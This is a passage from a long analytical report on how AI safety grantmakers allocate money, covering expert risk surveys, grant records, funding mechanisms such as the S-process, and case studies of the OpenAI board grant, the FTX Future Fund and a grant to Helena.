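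Asking experts to predict their panel's answers can also mislead readers. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, and its first report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. Readers objected. As a comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still give that answer if they expect 23% of their colleagues to choose the rapid scenario.

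Other timelines are much shorter. In *AI 2027*, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI systems overtake human AI researchers in 2027, although most of its writers' median forecasts were somewhat later. In the Cybernews poll, about two-thirds of researchers said that AGI already existed (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five (19.4%), according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than the institute's definition.

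These differences matter for slow projects. Suppose a programme to enhance human intelligence starts now and takes 15 years. On the institute's AGI forecasts, it has roughly a three in four chance of finishing before AGI arrives. On AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence, the chance of finishing in time is about even, and on the date for full automation it is much better than even. A grantmaker who funds the programme is inconsistent only if they themselves expect AGI soon and expect no benefit from the programme before it finishes.

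### What people in AI safety say

The highest estimates mostly come from people who work on the problem. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also cites an estimate of about 50%, with no stated deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that everyone dying is "the most likely outcome" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

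Irving's estimate comes from interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, conducted with current and former staff of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the sample isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to opinion inside the companies, but they may better reflect what AI safety grantmakers hear, since grantmakers talk to safety researchers more than to most other people in AI.

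Social pressure can also push answers down. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which covers an earlier survey of people working on AI risk, recalled being uneasy about answering a similar survey honestly in 2020. They wanted to say 65% where they expected reputable colleagues to say 10%, and worried about making the community look weird. They gave their honest figure anyway, but other respondents may have lowered theirs.

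Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to p(doom) estimates altogether because nobody can prove or disprove them. That is a good reason not to treat a p(doom) of 50% as a measurement, but neither her objection nor the Breakthrough Journal's similar complaint refutes the charge of inconsistency.

### Whether the field covers the right work

The LessWrong author's other premise is that most current safety work will not help. The closest survey evidence comes from AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, which surveyed alignment researchers in 2024. Most respondents did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, or that the field was covering the plausible approaches well enough. AE Studio had already argued for funding neglected approaches, so it had an interest in this result.

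The result supports looking beyond the usual proposals, but it is weaker than the author's premise. Researchers can think the field is behind schedule and still expect its work to lower the risk. They can also agree that something is missing without agreeing on what it is. Ten people who each want a different neglected idea funded would all say that coverage is poor, but their agreement wouldn't help a funder judge which ideas are good.

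AI researchers more broadly might want funding to go to a different field. In the Cybernews poll, 37.9% named malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as concentrated power and economic upheaval, ahead of alignment failures. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. Work on any of these problems could be bold or ordinary, so these views don't favor either kind of project.

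### Who should want more variance

In the simple threshold model, a wider spread of outcomes helps only if p(doom) is above 50%. Very few people in the large surveys seem to be that pessimistic. Only 26% of AI Impacts' respondents put p(doom) at 25% or more, so the share above 50% must be smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts it far below 50% even if AI progress is rapid.

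At the median researcher's p(doom) of 10%, raising the spread from 1 to 1.5 would cut the chance of survival from 90% to 80%. For Williams, whose p(doom) is 70%, it would raise the chance from 30% to 36%. Irving is on the dividing line between these cases, where spread makes no difference. Someone at 10% can still support an unusual project that might do a lot of good and is very unlikely to do harm, but should do so because of its average effect.

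Williams's 70% estimate of the danger also applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown, so the natural response is to fund work that makes either more likely. Some of that work is conventional, such as drafting legislation.

Putting the probability of AI catastrophe above 50% isn't enough on its own to justify favoring high-variance projects, because the number doesn't show what the person is unsure about. If someone says 70% because they think alignment is probably hopeless but may turn out to be easy, the mixed-worlds objection applies and they should avoid variance.

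Averages can hide how much experts disagree about AI risk. A mean estimate of 20%, for example, could come from a group in which everyone says 20%, or from one in which a fifth are almost sure of catastrophe and the rest are almost sure of survival. A funder who adopts the average as their own p(doom) may be combining the views of people who are fairly confident of opposite outcomes.

The median expert puts the risk by 2100 five times higher in the institute's rapid-progress scenario than in its other scenario, so some of the uncertainty about risk comes from uncertainty about the speed of progress. By 2030, funders will be able to see which scenario is more accurate. This gives them some reason to prepare drastic projects now and decide later whether to carry them out, although by the median expert's estimates, even rapid progress wouldn't justify seeking variance for its own sake.

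People with similar estimates also act on them very differently. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, but stays at the company because he believes his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, who proposed "playing to your outs", left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% of researchers wanted to slow the most powerful systems and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. A grantmaker with a p(doom) of 30% who funds evaluations may likewise believe that evaluations reduce the risk more than less conventional projects would. Showing that this grantmaker is inconsistent would require knowing what they think each project would achieve, which none of these surveys measured.

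## Grant records: what AI safety funders pay for and why

Nobody has surveyed grantmakers about what they expect each project to achieve, but enough of their grants are public to test part of the complaint against them. A grant can be bold because the funder risks a lot of money on one team, or unconventional because few other funders would consider the work. The complaint on LessWrong is mostly about whether funders support unconventional work.

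### Large grants for familiar work

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (finding and training people for the field). The funder expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total, and committed $352 million in August alone. The head of this work attributes the faster pace partly to shorter AI timelines.

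Coefficient Giving has also made its approvals faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. As with the voting rules for five funders, needing fewer approvals should help strange projects most. If each person has a 30% chance of approving a good strange project, going from three required approvals to two raises its chance of passing from 3% to 9%, while an ordinary project with a 90% chance per person goes only from 73% to 81%. Real approvers read the same write-up, so their decisions aren't independent, and the actual gain is probably smaller.

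In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The funder's *Project Tailwind* is a public call for people to start organisations, supported by talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

These changes address the criticism about timelines better than the one about strangeness. Coefficient Giving describes four recent AI safety grants in some detail.

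| Grantee | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation for rigorous alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years | Expanding an existing research lab |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Benchmarks, data and the economics of AI |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to start | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

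Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is its largest ever for AI safety, and nearly as large as everything it committed to this work in 2024. Epoch AI will receive at least 2.7 times as much per year as it did over the previous four years. But all four grants pay for research or measurement, which the field has always funded. The grant to the mathematicians' institute is probably the least ordinary, mainly because Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after first speaking with Tsimerman.

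Four examples that a funder chose to publicise aren't a fair sample of its grants. The funder may have left out stranger grants because they were small or sensitive. Conventional work can also have a very uncertain payoff, so $160 million for alignment research could well be a high-variance bet.

Project Tailwind seems to have a similar balance. It says AI lacks equivalents of aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors, institutions that are familiar elsewhere but would be new to AI. While recruiting in May 2026, Coefficient Giving listed missing projects that included a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

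A small share of a growing budget can still be a lot of money. If 1% of Coefficient Giving's commitments went to unconventional projects in both 2024 and 2026, the amount would have risen from $1.7 million to $10 million. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish this share, and people would disagree about which grants to count.

### Eighty-eight grants from one round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommended grants worth $34.3 million, all from Jaan Tallinn. The five largest were for the AI Futures Project, the AI Policy Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), SecureDNA and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

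One simple way to identify unconventional grants is to check whether the grantee's name, the receiving charity or the stated purpose refers to an idea from the LessWrong discussion: amplifying human intelligence, buying out chokepoints in the supply of computing power, working through churches, or protecting whistleblowers. Only one grant qualifies, the $251,000 (0.7% of the total) that went to OAISIS through the charity Whistleblower-Netzwerk.

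This rule misses some grants because nearly every stated purpose is "general support", and a name like Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company that got $667,000, doesn't show what the money is for. The list also includes the Open Memetics Institute, the Vitalism Charity Project and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which most foundations would probably find odd. Adding those three raises the share to 1.9%. Tallinn seems willing to fund unusual projects, since his earlier grants supported longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights.

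Michael Dickens's review of AI safety, which Rethink Priorities commissioned, covers 34 areas and 77 organisations. He estimates that work on getting safety policies adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research does, and cites a count of three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He also argues that much current work would be most useful if transformative AI were more than 15 years away.

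Dickens acknowledges that he had three months for his review and no background in policy, and that he looked closely at only two areas, AI's effects on animals and advocacy about extinction risk. He chose advocacy partly because he already thought it was neglected, so his review isn't independent evidence that it is. The policy work he recommends is conventional, so the gap he describes isn't a shortage of strange projects.

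An area is neglected if the next dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. Low spending alone doesn't prove this, because an area with 0.7% of the money may already have all it can use. Whether the low share is a mistake depends on what causes it.

### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. In May 2026, its recruiters told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. They said that if it hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year. They had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

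Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could use an extra $10 million well, including METR and the research training programme MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary recommenders, who have sometimes included Alexander, to investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this process works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

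A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving gave several reasons why a good organisation might still want money. It might be looking for other funders, have received a grant recently, or be waiting for somebody to investigate it. Its next project might be worthwhile but below the funder's bar. Coefficient Giving's staff were also spending more time finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. They had closed an open request for proposals to free up time for this.

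That is a reasonable answer, but it means the shortage results partly from Coefficient Giving's own choice. It could spend faster by giving more to groups it already knows, but it has decided its staff can do more good by creating new groups.

A staff shortage could leave small, strange projects unfunded even if nobody minded that they were strange. Suppose every investigation takes 40 hours, whatever the size of the grant, and the funder is short of staff time but not money. A $100,000 project then has to do a hundred times as much good per dollar as a $10 million project to justify the same 40 hours. Someone who felt qualified to make grants for human intelligence amplification messaged a couple of people at Coefficient Giving to ask whether it was worth applying for a job, and got no reply. The people contacted may have had no interest in the subject, or no time to answer.

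### Too few good proposals

Another possibility is that funders would pay for bold projects if they received good proposals. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, likewise thinks organisations and founders are scarcer than money.

The usual application makes this shortage worse because it requires one person to notice a gap, design a project to fill it, and convince the funder that they are the right person to run it. If one person in five could do each of these well, and the abilities were unrelated, fewer than one in a hundred could do all three. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tries to separate these jobs. It pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for ideas it uses, then helps find a leader for the project, who need not be the person who thought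 of it.

Some unusual proposals do reach funders and fail. One commenter on *Let's fund weird AI safety projects* had worked on messages to future AI systems about why preserving humans would be useful to them, but couldn't get any funding. This doesn't show whether the proposal was good.

The number of proposals also depends on what people expect funders to like. Few people will spend a month planning a project they believe nobody will support, and founders who need a salary will adjust their plans to match recent grants. A funder could then truthfully report that it receives hardly any good, unusual proposals, even though its own reputation had discouraged them. A shortage of proposals is better evidence that good, unusual projects are scarce if it persists after the funder has publicly asked for them.

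### What Good Ventures is willing to fund

Most of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and decided not to enter some others. The affected areas included research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration.

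Discussing the decision with critics online, Moskovitz said that he spends some energy on every area he funds, and that this is harder when he lacks conviction about the work. For some causes, he would much prefer someone who felt strongly about them to take over. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, told him that such decisions discouraged people from speaking or acting freely. Moskovitz accepted that there had been a chilling effect but said he hadn't intended it.

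In 2024 Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund MIRI, Lightcone, any kind of intelligence enhancement work, or almost any of the people he credited with creating the field. He thought it wanted grantees who would never say anything weird or controversial. Habryka had a stake in the dispute because he runs Lightcone. He warned that he was partly speculating, but he was confident about the general pattern.

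The head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that most guesses they had seen about why it rejected projects were wrong. It often passed over good work because another funder was a better fit, or because staff had other priorities that quarter. They did confirm that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. But they thought Habryka had greatly exaggerated this limit, and said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work if anybody proposed something good enough.

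Some of Habryka's list is now out of date. He had guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get funding, but two years later Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for it. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds, and to considering more right-of-centre AI policy and some research on the long-term future. Its announcement did not mention intelligence enhancement. The reopening confirms that Good Ventures had limited what it would fund, but shows that the limits weren't permanent. Moskovitz is now also one of the larger funders in the first round of Habryka's new grantmaking platform.

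In an older exchange, a manager at EA Funds said they weren't aware of any grant it had rejected for being weird. They said EA Funds was excited to fund "weird things that make sense" and could easily refer others to private donors. Someone replied that this condition rules out ideas that make sense to the applicant but not to the manager. The manager answered that the same is true of individual donors, and suspected that a wider range of decision-makers would just lower the bar for funding.

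Both of them may be right. A grantmaker who can't follow an unfamiliar argument will record the project as weak without thinking that they rejected it for being strange. The manager's denial is good evidence that EA Funds had no rule against weird projects, but it can't show that they got an equal hearing. It is also weak evidence about Good Ventures, which has far more money and had publicly closed some areas to funding.

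### Who the grantmakers are

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, blames the grantmakers' backgrounds. He looked up the staff of five major AI safety funders and counted four people with academic-style research backgrounds for every political advocate, and essentially nobody who had made grants at a traditional philanthropy. He suspects that former researchers feel more comfortable funding research and are friendlier with the people who do it.

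This fits Dickens's estimate that research gets more than ten times as much money as implementation, but the grantmakers' backgrounds may not be the cause. Funders may have hired researchers because they had already decided to fund research. Familiarity can also make people stricter, as it did in the medical school competition.

Green-Lowe wants funders to score applications against written criteria. He used to run funding competitions for homelessness services, where a programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Written criteria would make it harder for grantmakers to reject a project just because it made them uncomfortable, and would let critics see what the funder valued.

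But a plan to enhance human intelligence would produce no results in its first few years that could be counted the way apartments can. A rubric based on measurable outcomes would probably favor evaluations and training programmes. Green-Lowe would let grantmakers overrule the score if they explained why, which would help if they were willing to do it for a project that might embarrass them.

### Judgements that a project would do harm

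Zabel and Parikh's comments in the 2023 debate are some evidence against the LessWrong author's claim that grantmakers haven't weighed the harm radical projects might do. In the 2024 argument, another critic recalled Open Philanthropy trying to restrain people who wanted to explain AI risks to policymakers. The critic believed it did so because these people were too inexperienced and could do too much damage. The critic thought this was a bad trade-off, but on this account Open Philanthropy was still weighing potential harm.

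The complaint that grantmakers haven't discussed the question openly is stronger. Dickens says that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why. His own research found that peaceful protests increased public support. If those who disagree have better evidence, he can't learn from it until they publish it.

AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together to work on research projects, is a similar case. When its organisers were short of money, a commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning it down, and asked whether anyone had written the case against it. In 2025 the camp got $200,000 from one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's three groups of recommenders and nothing from the other two. Outsiders still can't tell whether that group noticed a strength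 the others missed or overlooked a problem.

Funders have fair reasons for keeping quiet about particular applicants, but they could still explain why they think a type of project does harm.

### How to tell these explanations apart

Several of these causes could be at work together. They would leave different traces in funders' private records.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
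| Too few grantmakers | Unusual applications wait longer or lapse, but do as well as others once someone investigates them |
| Too few good proposals | Few unusual applications arrive even after the funder asks for them, and outside reviewers also rate them poorly |
| Reputational limits | Grantmakers rate a project highly, but the donor declines it |
| Shared backgrounds | Reviewers from other professions rate the same proposals higher |
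| Judgements of harm | Notes from the time name a specific harm, and the grantmaker would object even if someone else paid |

It is especially useful to ask whether a grantmaker would object to another donor funding a project. A grantmaker who thinks the project is merely poor value should be happy to let someone else fund it, while one who thinks it is dangerous should want to warn the other donor.

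A funder could publish counts of its reasons for rejecting applications without identifying applicants. Suppose it drew 100 rejected applications at random and found that 20 were unusual, and that staff had rejected five of those 20 as harmful. That is a quarter, but with only 20 cases the true share could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The sample would still rule out the claims that fear of harm explains almost all of these rejections or almost none.

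Good Ventures' change of policy in October 2025 is another way to test whether its limits had been holding back good work on digital minds. If they had, grants in that area should have risen soon afterwards. A slow rise, or none, would suggest that good proposals were scarce, although a shortage of grantmakers could also cause a delay.

The evidence is most direct for staff shortages and reputational limits, because the funder has acknowledged both. The evidence on shared backgrounds is mostly circumstantial. Funders clearly reject some projects because they judge them harmful, but nobody outside the funders knows how many.

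### When one enthusiast is enough

Funders can also change how they combine reviewers' opinions. Suppose three reviewers give a strange project scores of 9, 2 and 2, and all give an ordinary project a 5. A funder who averages the scores picks the ordinary project, 5 to 4.3, but one who lets any reviewer champion a project goes by the highest score and picks the strange one.

Which project is better depends partly on what the scores mean. If each extra point stands for the same amount of good, the ordinary project is better because its average score is higher. But reviewers may use each extra point to mean that a project does some percentage more good. If that percentage is 13% or more, the strange project has the higher average value. If each point means twice as much good, the strange project is worth more than five times as much as the ordinary one.

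The champion may also be wrong. If a project deserves a 5 and reviewers' independent errors have a standard deviation of 2, the highest of three scores will average 6.7. A champion rule is therefore subject to the optimizer's curse even with a single project, and adding reviewers makes it worse.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a gentler version called the S-process. An abstract of its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes the process's aim as funding projects that excite at least one recommender, in preference to those that excite every recommender.

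The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process starts with a small advance called a Speculation Grant. An application that receives one is guaranteed consideration in the main round, and the fund says over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. An unusual project therefore needs an early supporter before most recommenders will evaluate it.

Each recommender then estimates how much good the first dollar to an organisation would do, and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. They discuss these estimates and can revise them. The funder similarly estimates how valuable it is to defer to each recommender. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns allocating money, each according to their own estimates (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In the 2025 round, Tallinn could make some final adjustments.

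Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to a strange project does 10 units of good, and that each additional dollar does steadily less, falling to zero at $200,000. The first dollar to an ordinary project does 6 units, falling steadily to zero at $600,000. The recommender's first $80,000 all goes to the strange project, because until then each additional dollar does more than 6 units of good there. After that, the recommender splits the money so that the next dollar would do equal good in either project. With $300,000 to allocate, the strange project gets about $117,000 and the ordinary one about $183,000.

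If another recommender has already given the strange project $100,000, this recommender adds only about $33,000 and gives the rest to the ordinary one. If everyone else thinks the strange project is worthless, it still gets its $117,000. Other recommenders can argue against it, but their low estimates don't cancel this recommender's high one.

The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, six in the Main Track and three each in tracks concerned with fairness and freedom. An artificial thirteenth, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, used the average of everyone's estimates, so its allocations show roughly how funding by average would look. Of the $3.6 million it allocated, 42% went to three established organisations: FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. It gave nothing to 57 of the 88 grantees, which together received $16.8 million, about half of the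 round's total.

Recommenders in the Freedom Track supplied $1.56 million of MIRI's $1.61 million and nearly all of PIBBSS's $1.01 million, while neither organisation received anything from the average. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the average determined only a tenth of the funding, and a larger budget would have reached more organisations. Thirty grants, including those to MATS and the Centre for Effective Altruism, got all their money from a single track, so support from only one track isn't a sign that a project is strange.

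The funder's trust matters as well as the recommenders' enthusiasm, so a champion whom Tallinn trusts can do much more for a strange project than one he doesn't. The fund had expected recommenders to allocate $2 million to $4 million in each of the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, but they allocated $14 million in the Freedom Track and $1.8 million in the Fairness Track.

Habryka is opening similar software to more donors. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he expects funders to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with a new round every three months. Donors can rank projects themselves or defer to evaluators they trust, and those who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, suppose a donor with $1 million is willing to fund a project up to $100,000, and a donor with $3 million is willing to fund it up to $150,000. They split the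 first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second donor covers the remaining $50,000, so the first pays $25,000 and the second pays $125,000.

Nobody on the platform can block another donor's grant, so a harmful project needs only one mistaken donor to get funded, as in the unilateralist's curse. Donors can read most of the evaluations before they commit, which gives critics a chance to dissuade them. However, the fees slightly discourage caution, because evaluators earn 2% of the money given on their recommendation and nothing for persuading a donor not to give.

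### Regrantors, private funds and small grants

Manifund's regrantors are champions with their own budgets. The platform distributed about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025. The average grant was roughly $26,000, small enough for a funder to try a strange idea cheaply. Coefficient Giving published about as many AI safety grants that year, but they totaled more than 50 times as much money.

An independent regrantor may still lack the knowledge to judge such ideas. In *why i funded pibbss*, a regrantor thought that Manifund's regrantors were well placed to support speculative research but admitted not really knowing how to evaluate it. The regrantor gave the money to PIBBSS so that its experts could choose which research to support. If many regrantors defer to the same experts, they will make fewer independent bets than their number suggests.

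Longview, which advises large donors, keeps its bolder grants out of public view. Its public fund made six grants in 2025 with $1.5 million from 2,171 donors. It also has private funds for people giving more than $100,000, and only they receive the reports. Longview says this lets it support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". If privacy makes bold grants easier, fear of publicity probably helps prevent them elsewhere. Privacy also means that public grant records undercount bold projects, perhaps by a lot, since Longview directed over $50 million across all its work in 2025. But outsiders can't warn a funder about a dangerous project they have never heard of.

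EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017, and replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will mostly make grants of less than $150,000 to people starting new projects. It describes its approach as hits-based giving and plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why.

So far the fund has only about $1 million, which would pay for seven grants of just under $150,000 or 40 grants of $25,000. At the 4% hit rate that Lewars borrowed from venture capital, seven grants would have a 75% chance of producing no hits, compared with 20% for 40 grants. Unless it raises more money, the fund will have to make very small grants to have a good chance of funding one of the big successes it is counting on.

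## Cases: bold bets and what came of them

Grant records show what funders paid for, but seldom what came of it. For five bold bets, there is enough public information to trace some of what happened next: a grant that came with a seat on OpenAI's board, a fund that lost its donor within a year, a disputed grant to an organisation called Helena, a British government programme on mathematical safety guarantees, and the attempt to make people smarter.

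These cases are included because people have debated them publicly and because each was risky for a different reason. They are not a representative sample of bold grants, since quiet failures and successes rarely attract public debate. Even five grants drawn at random would reveal very little about the mean payoff. If one bold grant in a hundred is a hit, a random sample of five will contain no hits 95% of the time. If payoffs follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, there is a 69% chance that all five will fall below the mean. Individual cases can show that a particular kind of gain or loss happens, but not how often.

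### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended $30 million for OpenAI, a non-profit founded in 2015. Good Ventures lists the grant as $10 million a year for three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work the money funded.

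Open Philanthropy thought the few organisations at the frontier of AI research would largely determine how much safety work happened and how seriously people took it. It expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with an important organisation to a bet on one line of research. It was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

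Open Philanthropy also disclosed that it thought OpenAI's initial emphasis on distributing AI widely might increase the danger. It further disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably made the partnership easier to arrange, but they also gave outsiders a reason to doubt Open Philanthropy's judgement of it.

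The forecast about OpenAI's importance was right, but the influence is much harder to assess. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, a rival company. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

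Critics see that episode as proof that the grant bought no lasting power over OpenAI. Some add that the grant gave the company a reputation for safety and encouraged people who cared about safety to work there. A defender answered that outsiders can rarely see what one director achieves, and that Karnofsky had pressed the rest of the leadership to spend time on safety and governance. The defender also almost ruled out the possibility that OpenAI would never have started without Open Philanthropy. That is surely correct, because OpenAI had existed for more than a year before the grant, but critics don't need to claim otherwise. The relevant comparison is with an OpenAI that had $30 million less or had to accept worse terms from somebody else.

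In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky was asked whether he regretted the grant to OpenAI. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal, but thought OpenAI had also done some good and set important precedents.

Whether the grant did more good than harm could depend on very small effects. Suppose the money brought dangerous AI forward by one day, and an extra day of preparation would have raised the probability of survival by 0.001 percentage points. The board seat more than made up for the lost day if it raised that probability by more than 0.001 points, perhaps by getting one good safety team started. Nobody can measure either effect nearly that precisely, so reasonable people can look at the same history and disagree about whether the grant did net good or net harm.

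Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years to assess whether OpenAI was a positive force and whether the partnership was changing anything. Someone who later searched for a published review found none. A review could have led the funder to stop paying, but it could not have undone any progress the money had already bought. The board seat mattered most over six years after the grant, long after the payments had ended. A funder that buys influence for use in an emergency therefore has to consider how to keep it until then.

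### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of his cryptocurrency exchange. It said it would give away at least $100 million in its first year, and it reported about $132 million in grants and investments by the end of June. It published a long list of projects it wanted people to start, invited applications from anyone, and gave budgets to dozens of regrantors. Critics of cautious funders have been asking for much the same things ever since. *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* speaks fondly of the "big lists of project ideas" and offers a new one. The post expresses great confidence in some of its ideas and calls others "completely harebrained", but does not say which are which.

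*Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because any grantmaker knows a limited number of people, places and subjects. It adds that a foundation can't hire full-time staff as fast as the field is growing. The argument is plausible if part-time grantmakers find projects that the professionals would have missed, but less so if both groups know the same people.

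The Future Fund collapsed before it could find out whether its bets had succeeded. In November 2022 FTX's customers tried to withdraw their money and the exchange couldn't pay. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably not honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Some grantees lost salaries they had been counting on, and others worried that they would have to return money they had already received, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover past payments. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to return almost $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

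None of this shows that the grants were bad. A funder can spread the risk that a project won't work across many projects, but a donor's collapse affects all of them at once. A hundred independent grants with a 1% hit rate have a 63% chance of producing at least one hit. If there is also a 20% chance that the donor collapses before paying, the figure falls to 51%, and more grants can't raise it above 80%.

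When a donor fails, a grantee can also end up worse off than if they had been rejected, even if the project itself was safe. Somebody who quits a job for a two-year grant and receives only six months of funding has lost more than somebody who never got the grant.

In a public interview in 2022, Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen that, with some caveats, he would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. A grantee who depends on one donor is exposed to that donor's gambles, so even a cautious research group can be making a high-variance bet without choosing to. Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk doesn't explain the fraud, though, and grantees couldn't have detected the fraud from it.

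Nobody knows what the grants would have achieved if they had been paid in full. Because the collapse cut off some projects for reasons unrelated to their quality, it might be useful to compare grantees who had received their money by November with similar grantees who were still waiting. The comparison would be rough, since the order of payment wasn't random and other donors rescued some projects, but it might reveal more about the grants than the argument over Bankman-Fried has.

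### Helena and the meaning of "hits-based"

In the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 to Helena for policy work on health security, including pandemic preparedness. The grant was unrelated to AI, but it is relevant here because of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about what a funder can justify by calling its approach hits-based.

A critic questioned Helena's expertise, alleged that it had misrepresented itself, and asked why Open Philanthropy had chosen it over other groups working on the same problem. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy was explicit about practising hits-based giving. Another participant thought this mostly failed to address the criticism. Hits-based giving could excuse inexperience if everything else looked promising, they argued, but a funder should still be able to give specific reasons why a grant might have a very large effect.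 The critic had found only one, the subject Helena worked on. The grant's defender agreed that the approach doesn't mean "throwing money at everything", but pointed out that inexperience was one of the critic's main complaints.

The demand for specific reasons seems right, because being willing to fund long shots doesn't help a funder choose between two of them. Suppose an established group has a 2% chance of changing pandemic policy, and a newcomer has a 1% chance of making the same change for the same money. Either grant would almost certainly fail but would be an enormous success if it worked. A hits-based funder should still choose the established group, because it is twice as likely to succeed.

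Open Philanthropy may well have had good reasons that it didn't publish. Policy work often depends on private relationships, and some biosecurity work is too sensitive to describe in public. The critic conceded that the complaint rested partly on a subjective reading of the organisation, and mainly asked for more detail. But outsiders can't tell an inspired long shot from a careless one if the funder doesn't give its reasons.

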